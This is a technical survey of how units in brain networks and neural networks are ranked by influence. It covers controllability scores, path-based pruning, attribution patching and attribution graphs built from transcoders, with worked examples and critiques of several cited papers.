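A count of links ignores the weight distribution, which hardly affected the correlation with strength in Patankar and colleagues' data but changed other results a good deal. In simulations, they rearranged the links of artificial networks to vary how strongly the networks were divided into communities. Networks with no community structure needed the least control energy when the weights followed a bell curve, but the most when the weights were fat-tailed. Wu-Yan, Betzel and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking measures of network controllability on canonical graph models*, compared eight kinds of artificial network under four weight distributions and found that differences in average controllability between nodes were more pronounced when the weights were less heavy-tailed.

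Patankar and colleagues then looked for a measure that would predict controllability better than strength does. They settled on weighted subgraph centrality, which adds up all the routes that leave a node and return to it:

$$\mathrm{WSC}(i)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(A^k)_{ii}}{k!}.$$

The discount of $1/k!$ for a route of $k$ links is the one Díaz uses when $\lambda=1$. The correlation with average controllability was 0.992 for bell-curve weights and 0.994 for fat-tailed ones. After correcting for connection strength, it was still 0.707 and 0.806.

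The last two numbers describe only the small amount of variation that connection strength left unexplained. A correlation of 0.986 accounts for about 97% of the variation, and a partial correlation of 0.707 accounts for half of the remaining 3%. The two measures are also mathematically similar. Average controllability adds up $(A^2)_{ii}$, $(A^4)_{ii}$ and so on, and weighted subgraph centrality adds up the same quantities with different discounts, plus the odd powers. The finding therefore relates two numbers calculated from the same matrix, and nobody stimulated a brain to test whether high-scoring regions had more influence.

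The measure also cannot rank units in a feedforward network. No path in such a network returns to its starting unit, so every unit scores exactly 1.

### The dispute over brain controllability

Interest in these scores grew after Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015), in *Controllability of structural brain networks*, reported that the brain is theoretically controllable from a single region and that densely connected regions are suited to moving it into easily reached states. Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, repeated the analysis on four other datasets and rejected the claim about single-region control. They confirmed that well-connected regions score higher on average controllability, but denied that this reveals anything specific to the brain.

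A single region can control the brain only if the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian is above zero. Gu and colleagues reported a mean of 2.5 × 10⁻²³ for this eigenvalue, with a standard deviation of 4.8 × 10⁻²³, which Tu and colleagues considered indistinguishable from zero. They argued that even if the true value were positive, steering the brain from one region would take an energy of about 10²³ in the model's units. With a more realistic limit on energy, a network of 110 regions needed inputs at about 30 of them. The order in which the team added regions made almost no difference, whether they started with the best-connected, started with the worst-connected, or chose at random.

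Tu and colleagues' other test is more important for ranking units. They randomly shuffled the entries of the connection matrices, which destroyed the brain's particular wiring, and recalculated the scores. Average controllability rose with connection strength just as before, so the relationship comes from how the score is defined and would appear in almost any network of this kind.

Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett, three members of the original team, replied in *RE: Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*. They pointed out that computers calculate such tiny eigenvalues unreliably, so a value close to zero doesn't prove that a network is controllable or that it isn't. They relied instead on separate proofs that these brain networks are structurally controllable from any single region. They agreed that control from one region takes too much energy to be possible in practice, but said the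 2015 paper had already made this clear. They also objected that the figure of about 30 regions depended on an arbitrary energy limit.

Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that 30 brain networks had a different combination of controllability scores from several standard types of random network. Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Brain controllability*, replied that this difference depended on how the random networks got their weights. In their simulations, different types of network separated clearly under one set of weights and overlapped under another. This dispute over whether brains differ from other networks doesn't affect the finding that, within one brain, average controllability and connection strength rank the regions in nearly the same order.

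Suweis and colleagues argue that a controllability score is useful only if its effects can be separated from those of simpler measures. They mention a 2018 study by Medaglia and colleagues, which concluded that a region's controllability affects how magnetic stimulation changes people's performance on cognitive tasks. Since controllability and connection strength are almost perfectly correlated, that result could be due to either.

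Manjunatha, Baron and colleagues wrote in *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* (2024) that the approach had had only limited success in predicting the outcomes of stimulation experiments. They attribute this to two problems. First, most studies try to control the whole brain, although current equipment can stimulate only one or two places at a time. Second, MRI maps treat every link as positive and equally strong in both directions, while real influence between regions can be negative or one-sided. They propose choosing a small target and estimating the links from recorded brain activity instead of MRI maps.

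### Pruning artificial networks

In an artificial network every weight is known, including its sign and direction, so the comparison should be cleaner. For years, the standard way to prune a network was by magnitude, deleting the weights closest to zero. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) trained the image classifier AlexNet, deleted its smallest weights and retrained the rest. This reduced the network from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy.

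*NISP* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) argued that judging each layer separately ignores what later layers do with its output. The method first scores the units in the last layer before the classifier, using activations recorded on data. It then works backward, multiplying each later unit's score by the absolute weight of the link to it and adding up the results to score the earlier unit. Starting from a score of 1 at y in the five-unit network, this gives 1.0 for d, 0.1 for c, 0.8 for b and 0.3 for a, the same absolute path sums as before. The sum is an upper limit on the damage a deletion can do, because the usual nonlinear functions never enlarge a change. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with many more layers than AlexNet, NISP cut the arithmetic by about 44% and lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point. The paper also reported better results than magnitude-based pruning.

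SynFlow applies a similar idea to single weights and uses no data at all. Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, replaced every weight with its absolute value and scored each one by the total strength of all the input-to-output paths that pass through it. The five-unit network shows how this differs from magnitude:

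| Link | Absolute weight | SynFlow score |
|---|---|---|
| a to c | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| d to y | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| b to d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b to y | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| c to y | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| a to d | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose we prune half the links. Pruning by magnitude keeps the link from a to c, the largest in the network, but deletes the link from c to y, so the largest link is no longer on any path to y. The only remaining path to y runs from b through d, with a strength of 0.5. Pruning by SynFlow score removes both links on the route through c and the weak link from a to d. It keeps both of b's paths, which have a total strength of 0.8.

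In a large network, pruning by magnitude can even delete a whole layer while other layers still have weights that could be removed, which cuts off the output completely. SynFlow avoids this by deleting weights in many small rounds and recalculating the scores each time. As a layer gets thinner, each remaining weight accounts for a larger share of the total, so its score rises. Tanaka and colleagues tested the method on twelve combinations of image classifier and dataset, deleting up to 99.99% of the weights before training. It matched or beat the other methods for pruning untrained networks.

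Later comparisons made the advantage look narrower. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested SynFlow and two other methods for pruning untrained networks. All three beat random pruning but produced less accurate networks than pruning by magnitude after training. When the team shuffled the positions of the kept weights within each layer, accuracy stayed the same or improved. The benefit came from the share of weights that a method kept in each layer, not from its choice of particular weights within a layer. Similarly, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, found that when methods removed whole units, retraining the smaller network from random weights usually worked about as well as keeping the selected weights.

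These results weaken the case for path-based pruning, but they don't show that weight size is the better guide to influence. An untrained network has random weights, so its strong paths don't reflect anything it has learned, and any score calculated from them will predict little about what it later learns. Magnitude pruning after training uses weights that already do something. Pruning also allows retraining, which lets the remaining units take over the work of the removed ones. Someone who steers a finished model doesn't retrain it, so they need to know what a particular unit does now.

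### When the rankings agree

The backward formula for total influence, $t_j=A_{yj}+\sum_k t_kA_{kj}$, gives an exact condition for a path-based ranking to match a ranking by connection strength. Suppose unit $j$ has no direct link to the target and every unit it feeds has the same total influence $t$. Then $t_j$ is $t$ times the sum of $j$'s outgoing weights. If those weights are all positive, the two rankings are identical, at least when strength counts only outgoing links. If $j$'s only outgoing link goes straight to the target, $t_j$ is that link's weight.

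The two rankings differ when the next units have unequal influence, as c and d do in the five-unit network. Raising c's link to y above 0.45 would rank a ahead of b, and the two rankings would agree again.

Brain maps nearly meet the condition. All their links are positive, and the usual scaling reduces the weight of long paths. Most regions connect to many others, so differences between neighbours tend to average out. There is also no specific target. The worm study did have one, and its most surprising prediction came from a bottleneck, where a handful of neurons served a particular group of muscles.

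Artificial networks also depart from the condition by having many negative weights. When a unit feeds a thousand others and roughly half of its contributions push the target up while half push it down, most of them cancel. Connection strength, NISP and SynFlow all add up the contributions as though they pushed the same way. A unit's absolute weights become a poorer guide to its signed total as its links increase and as more layers separate it from the target. Ranking by weight size is therefore most reliable for units one step from the output and least reliable for those in early layers.

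## How is the score calculated for neurons and attention heads?

The path sum in the five-unit network needed only the weights because the units were linear. Neurons in real networks apply a nonlinear function, so the strength of a link also depends on the state of the neuron that receives it. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A small change in its input therefore changes its output by the same amount if the total is positive, and has no effect if the total is negative.

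The calculation therefore multiplies each weight by the slope of the receiving unit's nonlinear function at its current input. If unit $i$ receives a total input $z_i$ and outputs $\sigma(z_i)$, the strength of the link from $j$ to $i$ is

$$J_{ij}=\sigma'(z_i)\,A_{ij},$$

and the backward formula for total influence still holds, with $J$ in place of $A$:

$$t_j=J_{yj}+\sum_k t_kJ_{kj}.$$

This recursion is the chain rule of calculus. Expanding it gives one term for every path from $j$ to $y$, and each term is the product of the weights and slopes along its path. Training software uses the same recursion to calculate gradients, so a single backward pass gives every unit's total influence on one chosen output.

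The scores depend on the input because the slopes do. Suppose c and d in the five-unit network are ReLU neurons. An input that turns both on gives the same scores as before, 0.1 for a and 0.8 for b. An input that turns on only c has the same effect as silencing d, so the scores are 0.2 for a and 0.3 for b. If only d is on, a's score is −0.1. A transformer neuron has a separate activation at every token, so the backward pass returns one score per neuron per token. Researchers usually average these scores over many prompts.

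### Scoring many outputs

A backward pass has to start from a single number, such as the difference between two logits. One pass is therefore enough to rank units by how far they push a model from one answer toward another. Scoring every unit against $m$ separate outputs takes $m$ passes. We can also work forward, changing one unit slightly and measuring the effect on all the outputs, but this takes one pass per unit. Either way takes a lot of compute for a model with millions of neurons and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, since scoring every neuron against every token would need 100,000 backward passes or millions of forward passes.

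Adding up the outputs first would reduce the computation to one backward pass, but positive and negative effects would cancel. The Gramian avoids this by adding up squared influences, and this sum can be estimated using random signs. Each draw gives every output a random sign, adds up the signed outputs, runs one backward pass from the total and squares each unit's result. Averaging over many draws brings the cross terms close to zero, which leaves approximately the sum of the squared influences. With $R$ draws, the relative standard error is at most $\sqrt{2/R}$, so 200 backward passes keep it to at most 10% for every unit's score, however many outputs there are. The same method can estimate a unit's influence on all later activity, with the later neurons as the outputs.

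Another option is to look for directions instead of units. Let $J$ now be the Jacobian from one whole layer to a later one. The direction in the earlier layer that produces the largest response in the later layer is the top right singular vector of $J$. Power iteration finds it by starting from a random direction $v$, calculating $J^\top(Jv)$, rescaling the result to length one and repeating. Each round needs only a few passes, without writing out $J$. But this direction usually spreads over many neurons, and the later layer's largest response may have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to change.

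### Moon's Gramian method

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applied Gramians directly to neurons. The method starts by running the network on one input $x$ and replacing every nonlinear function with its slope at that point. Small changes then follow

$$\delta h\approx B\,\delta x,\qquad \delta y\approx C\,\delta h,$$

where $h$ lists the activations of all the hidden neurons. $B$ holds the sensitivity of each neuron to the input, and $C$ holds the sensitivity of the output to each neuron.

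The next step forms two Gramians, $W_C=BB^\top$ for controllability and $W_O=C^\top C$ for observability. Nothing repeats over time in this model, so the Gramian's infinite sum has only one term. Moon then multiplies the two matrices and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ of $W_CW_O$. The square roots $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ are the Hankel singular values, which control engineers use to find the parts of a system that respond to its input and also affect its output. A neuron's importance is

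$$\mathrm{Imp}(j)=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;v_{i,j}^2 .$$

The first example has one input, set to 0.5, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. In the table, N1 and N2 are the neurons in the first hidden layer, and N3 and N4 are those in the second. The first three columns of numbers come from Moon, and the last two follow from the paper's weights.

| Neuron | Input sensitivity ($B$) | Entry in $C$ | Importance | Full slope of the output | Input sensitivity × full slope |
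|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.270 | 0.200 |
| N2 | −0.238 | 0 | 0.020 | −0.370 | 0.088 |
| N3 | 0.464 | 0.689 | 0.075 | 0.689 | 0.320 |
| N4 | 0.073 | −0.438 | 0.002 | −0.438 | −0.032 |

In Moon's ranking, N1 comes first and N4 is almost irrelevant. That order is nearly backward for steering this network, because a small increase in N1 changes the output by 0.270 times as much, the weakest effect of the four, while N4 has the second strongest.

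Part of the trouble is that "controllability" has two meanings here. In Moon's method, it means how easily the network's input moves a neuron. In the Gramians for the five-unit network, the control input entered at the node itself, so a high score meant that the node moved other nodes. Both uses are legitimate, since controllability always depends on where the input enters. But someone who injects a change at a neuron doesn't need the network's input to excite it, so they care about how strongly the neuron moves the output, which Moon calls observability.

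Moon's observability scores are zero for every neuron before the last hidden layer, because the matrix $C$ counts only direct links to the output. Applying the chain rule fixes this by adding the contributions of indirect paths. For example, N1 contributes 0.372 through N3 and −0.102 through N4, for a total of 0.270.

Putting the full slopes into $C$ would still not change the ranking. With a single input, $B$ is one column, and the only eigenvector of $W_CW_O$ with a nonzero eigenvalue is $B$ scaled to length one. Each unit's importance is then its squared input sensitivity times the same constant for every unit, whatever $C$ contains. The simplest remedy is to rank by the full slope alone, which takes one backward pass to compute.

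To compare inputs, Moon used a larger network with two input units, two hidden layers of three neurons each and two output units. Its neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At the input (0.3, −0.2), the squared input sensitivities were 0.470, 0.136 and 0.092 in the first layer and 0.143, 0.059 and 0.020 in the second. At (−2, −2), which was meant to saturate the neurons (push them to where their slopes are close to zero), they were 0.110, 0.030 and 0.018 in the first layer and 0.028, 0.010 and 0.004 in the second. All six fell by a factor of about four to six, and only the second- and third-largest swapped places. The largest Hankel singular value dropped from 0.198 to 0.060. Moon adds that the main eigenvector shifted toward the less saturated neurons, but gives no importance scores for the second input.

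However, the paper's figures for the second input don't follow from its printed weights, which give about 0.002, 0.001 and 0.016 for the first layer and 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.004 for the second. With these scores, the third neuron in the first layer moves from fourth at the original input to first by a wide margin. Saturation can therefore reorder the neurons much more than it does in the paper's figures. Neither example includes an intervention on a neuron, so the paper doesn't test whether the ranking predicts anything.

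### Attribution patching

A slope gives the effect per unit of change. In activation patching, the size of the change comes from a second prompt, so a quick estimate of the result is

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation on the first prompt, $a'$ is its activation on the second and $F$ is the chosen output. This is attribution patching. For an attention head, whose activation is a vector, the product is a dot product. The last column of the table above is the same calculation for a small change in the network's input, divided by the size of that change.

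Attribution patching is appealing because it takes little compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that it scores every unit on a pair of prompts with two forward passes and one backward pass. Activation patching would need a separate run for each combination of neuron and token, and they count 2.7 billion of these for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They therefore recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running activation patching on the highest scorers. One extra run is enough to expose a false positive, but a unit that the filter wrongly scores near zero may never be tested.

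Attribution patching and the plain slope can rank units differently. Suppose a has a slope of 0.1 and b has a slope of 0.8. If the second prompt raises a by 10 and b by 0.1, attribution patching gives 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 for a and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for b. So a accounts for more of the difference between the two prompts, although b is still the better place to inject a change of fixed size. Researchers should multiply the slope by the difference in activations if they want to explain a behaviour, or by the size of the change they plan to inject if they want to steer it.

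Because the estimate is linear, the scores of separate parts of a state add up to the score of the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove this for perpendicular directions and point out that patching one part can therefore move the output further than patching the whole state, if the other parts move it in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction trained for a large effect moved the answer between "great" and "terrible" about three times as far as replacing the entire final state. Such a direction may be useful for steering, but its large effect is poor evidence that the network itself relies on it that heavily.

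### Choosing which paths count

Path patching measures influence along chosen routes only, whereas total influence includes every route. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) describes it as an extension of activation patching to multi-step computation paths. To isolate b's route through d in the five-unit network, a researcher passes the changed value of b to d but the old value of b to y. Raising b by 1 then moves y by 0.5. Passing the changed value only to y isolates the direct path and moves y by 0.3.

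In this linear case the two results add up to the total of 0.8, but in a nonlinear network they may not. Suppose y is a ReLU neuron whose total input starts at −0.6. Either route alone leaves the input below zero, so y's output stays at 0. Both together raise the input to 0.2, so y outputs 0.2. Path patching also needs a separate run for every route, so it suits a short list of candidates better than a whole network.

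A backward pass can make the same kind of selection with little compute by blocking the gradient at certain units. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scores MLP neurons this way, letting the gradient reach each neuron through attention and the residual stream but not through other MLPs. This undervalues neurons that work mainly through later MLPs. Leaving those paths in counts the same effect more than once, because early and late neurons on a path both get credit for it. In Moon's network, for example, the products in the last column add up to 0.288 in the first layer and again in the second. The paper's main finding, that the behaviour comes to depend on fewer neurons during training, held up when the researchers removed the block on Pythia-1B, a small open model.

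That double counting is a problem only when choosing a set of units, because two units with high scores may lie on the same path. For a change to a single neuron, the score should include the neuron's entire effect.

### Three routes through an attention head

A unit can affect a later attention head in three ways. For each token, the head calculates a query, a key and a value from the stream. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the attention weight between them, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

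$$o_t=\sum_s\alpha_{ts}v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d}}{\sum_u e^{q_t\cdot k_u/\sqrt d}},$$

where $t$ is the current token, $s$ and $u$ run over it and the earlier ones, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a query. A small change upstream therefore changes the output by

$$\delta o_t=\sum_s\alpha_{ts}\,\delta v_s+\sum_s v_s\,\delta\alpha_{ts}.$$

The first sum covers the value route, which changes what the head copies. The second covers the query and key routes, which change where the head copies from. A backward pass adds up all three routes, and recording the gradient separately at the queries, keys and values shows how much each contributes.

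A head that finds the right token relies on its queries and keys, and slopes can badly underestimate the effect of changing them. Suppose a head gives one of two tokens a weight of 0.99. The slope of that weight with respect to the match score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the linear estimate predicts that the weight will drop by about 0.1. The weight actually falls from 0.99 to below 0.01.

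Kramár and colleagues found that many of the units that attribution patching missed were queries and keys of this kind. To fix this, they compute the exact attention weights after each change and use slopes only for the rest of the network. The extra computation is less than two forward passes in total.

They also found neurons whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. If the true effects are 5.0 and −4.5, the total is 0.5, but a 10% error in the second changes the estimate to 0.05 or 0.95. To address this, they block the gradient at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This recovers some of the missed neurons but requires roughly one more backward pass per layer. It helps less when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular ones.

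### Agreement with activation patching

Early checks were mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two methods on links between components, not on the components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2=0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. Five months later, Kramár and colleagues tested several substitutes for activation patching that needed less compute, on models of up to 12 billion weights. They found that attribution patching was the best of these, even without their corrections to it.

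The choice of unit matters a lot. Jafari and colleagues used sentences where a model must work out who receives something, such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". For the outputs of whole MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with activation patching, which makes it useless there. Their method, RelP, reached 0.956 with the same amount of computation.

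RelP keeps the backward pass but replaces some of the slopes. For a GELU neuron, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope of the curve. At an input of −0.9, the ratio is 0.18 and the slope is −0.06, so they differ in sign. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, which removes paths through the queries and keys from the sum. This may be one reason its advantage over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs. However, the correlation describes only layer outputs on one task. Altering the slopes also means that the path sum is no longer the exact response to a small change.

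Researchers have also used this kind of score to select individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons selected with gradients were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the methods more broadly, on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, and it was above 40% on all five factual-recall tasks. The paper also compares complete rankings of attention heads using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so the two methods put roughly 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the same order.

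A ranking that is good overall can still place an important unit too low. On GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads for the recipient task, but it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

Zhang and Wang correct the estimates by measuring how the slope of the final output changes along the patch. This takes one additional backward pass, or several if the patch is split into steps. Correcting instead for the curvature of the patched unit's own nonlinear function made the estimates far worse, and that curvature had almost no relationship to the curvature of the whole network's response (a correlation of 0.04). With five steps, measuring the output slope reduced the error on the recipient task in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5%. On factual recall, the error remained between 32% and 64%, so those tasks still require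 direct measurement.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the extra computation for interventions instead. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons in a layer have the same sign. They measure 256 neurons per layer exactly, some drawn from across the ranking and the rest from the top, and shift the remaining estimates by the median error of the neurons drawn from across the ranking. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by at least 75% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% for one model on the recipient task.

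In that comparison, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons per prompt, which may be the most useful detail for choosing units. The correction mainly improved the estimates for lower-ranked neurons. Someone who needs only a handful of neurons can probably skip the correction, provided they measure a few hundred of the top candidates before choosing.

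## How is the score calculated for learned features?

A backward pass can score neurons and attention heads because they are part of the model's own computation. Learned features are not, so adding up paths between them requires a version of the model that computes with features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025, and their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, also defines a path-based score for ranking features.

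### Replacing an MLP with a transcoder

A sparse autoencoder can list the features at one layer, but any effect on a later layer's features passes through the MLPs in between, where it spreads over many nonlinear neurons. A transcoder approximates an MLP by predicting its output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once, so the links between features bypass the MLP's neurons.

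Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{l}=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W^{l}_{\text{enc}}x^{l}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{l'}.$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves its input unchanged above a learned threshold and returns zero below it. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on active features.

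The team's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. When the team replaced the research model's MLPs with the 10-million-feature transcoder, the resulting network predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

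Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a transcoder with 2 million features on a model with 2 billion weights, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on a model with 9 billion. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that every model needs its own transcoder and that researchers typically use the method only on short prompts. Their tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and they built graphs from whole hidden states instead.

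The type of transcoder also determines which paths exist. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but if the original model strengthens the idea of Copenhagen step by step, the cross-layer graph omits that process.

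### Building the graph for one prompt

A replacement that agrees with the original half the time is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They run the original model once and hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. They then add the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The local model matches the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, but only because these differences correct the transcoder's errors.

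The attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the output logits and the error nodes. A feature that is active on three tokens appears as three nodes. The link from node $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the slope of $t$'s total input with respect to it. The slope covers routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention weights, but not through other MLPs. One backward pass from $t$ gives all its incoming links, which add up to its total input. A link therefore measures how much $s$ currently contributes, like attribution patching with a replacement value of zero.

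An error node contains the part of one MLP's output, at one token, that the transcoder did not predict. It has outgoing links but no incoming ones, because the graph contains no information about how that part was computed.

In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter, and these lead to features that promote "DAG".

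A ranking based on the fixed weights between features would be simpler because it needs no prompt, but it would give credit for links that the model rarely or never uses. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never both active in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

### Normalised influence and pruning

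Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and divide each node's incoming links by their total, so that they add up to one. They then sum influence over all paths, using the same matrix inverse as for total influence. A node's score is its summed influence on the output logits, weighted by each logit's probability.

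You can picture the score using a random walk backward from the output. At each node, the walk follows an incoming link with probability equal to that link's share. A node's normalised influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

Suppose a and b in the five-unit network both have an activation of 1. Then c is 2.0, d is 0.4 and y is 0.9. The links into y are 0.3 from b, 0.2 from c and 0.4 from d, so their shares are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The links into d are −0.1 from a and 0.5 from b, so their shares are 0.17 and 0.83. Unit b's influence is therefore 0.33 + 0.44 × 0.83 = 0.70.

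| Unit | Signed contribution to y | Contribution as a share of y | Normalised influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Unit b still scores higher than a, but a's score is almost three times its real share because its two routes no longer cancel. Unit a also now scores higher than c.

To prune the graph, the team sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. A similar step keeps the links that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. (The paper's pseudocode multiplies the influence matrix by the logit weights on the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero. The description in the main text is correct.)

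*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps. It prunes with the same two thresholds but keeps every error node. Each graph explains the activation of one feature at one step, not the whole image.

### What the scaling discards

Normalised influence is a share of the input that the graph accounts for, so it doesn't measure the size or direction of an effect. Suppose two features have links of +10 and −10 to a logit, and no other node has a link to it. Each gets a share of 0.5, although their contributions cancel. If both links were 0.1, the shares would be the same, but removing one feature would move the logit by 0.1 instead of 10.

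Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative links to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. The feature with the +10 link would then get the whole share and the other would get nothing, even though removing either would move the logit by the same amount.

We can recover the actual contributions from the original links by dividing each signed link into a feature by that feature's activation, leaving the links into the logit unscaled, and then adding up the paths. In the five-unit network, the links into d become −0.25 and 1.25, and the sums return to 0.1 for a and 0.8 for b. Dividing each sum by the unit's own activation gives the effect per unit of dose.

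However, signed scaling is fragile when inputs nearly cancel. A feature with inputs of +10 and −9.9 has an activation of 0.1, so its scaled links are 100 and −99, and a small error in either can overwhelm the result. Absolute shares always stay between zero and one, so they are a reasonable choice for shrinking a graph, and Ameisen and colleagues mainly use them for that.

Merging nodes can also hide cancellation. Mazur and colleagues add up a feature's links over all image positions, which cuts a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. They warn that opposite effects at different positions can cancel out in the sum.

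### How well influence predicts interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested the score on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Normalised influence, which counts indirect paths, predicted the size of the shift best, followed by the feature's direct link to the logit and then its activation.

The team also compared the influence of one feature on another with the relative change in the second feature's activation when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, was 0.72. That is good for a score that needs no interventions, but the test was fairly easy. The team kept attention fixed during its interventions, as in the graphs, and notes that this nearly guarantees that the predicted direct effects will appear. The harder test is whether effects continue through further features as predicted.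 The comparison also used absolute changes, so it couldn't detect a wrong sign.

A more general check compared the effects of the same small changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement worsened significantly over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Scores for early features are therefore less reliable, since their paths to the output cross the most layers.

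### Using influence to swap answers

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested whether features from these graphs could be used to replace one answer with another. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". For each swap, they suppressed features associated with the original state and amplified features from another state's graph, letting attention respond freely. The swap succeeded if the new capital's first token appeared in the model's continuation. The ICML 2026 abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596 interventions, while the June 2026 preprint reports 44,596.

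Birardi and Paulo first kept the features that made up 95% of a graph's influence, then ran the model on a few related prompts to see which words each feature responded to or promoted. They sorted the features into labelled groups, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)", and used these groups for the swaps. For comparison, they selected the most influential features regardless of label, until their combined influence matched that of the labelled groups. They also tried random features from the same layers.

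On 2,450 swaps between US states, the labelled groups succeeded 72.8% of the time, the most influential features 4.2% and the random features 0.7%. The labelled groups also did best on the other three topics, with success rates ranging from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters.

The gap is partly due to the number of attempts. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled groups and counted the best result. A smaller experiment, which tried to change the answers for 49 other states to Austin, makes this easier to see:

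| Features amplified | States with at least one success | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically labelled groups | 40 of 49 | 30.1% |
| Groups chosen by a person | 38 of 49 | 26.2% |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |
| 200 most influential features | 1 of 49 | 2.0% |

The top 100 influential features were tried in only one combination per state. Per attempt, the labelled groups still have a clear advantage over the top 100, but it shrinks from nearly sevenfold to about two and a half times. The groups chosen by a person used only four amplified features per attempt on average, with about a tenth of the top 100's combined influence.

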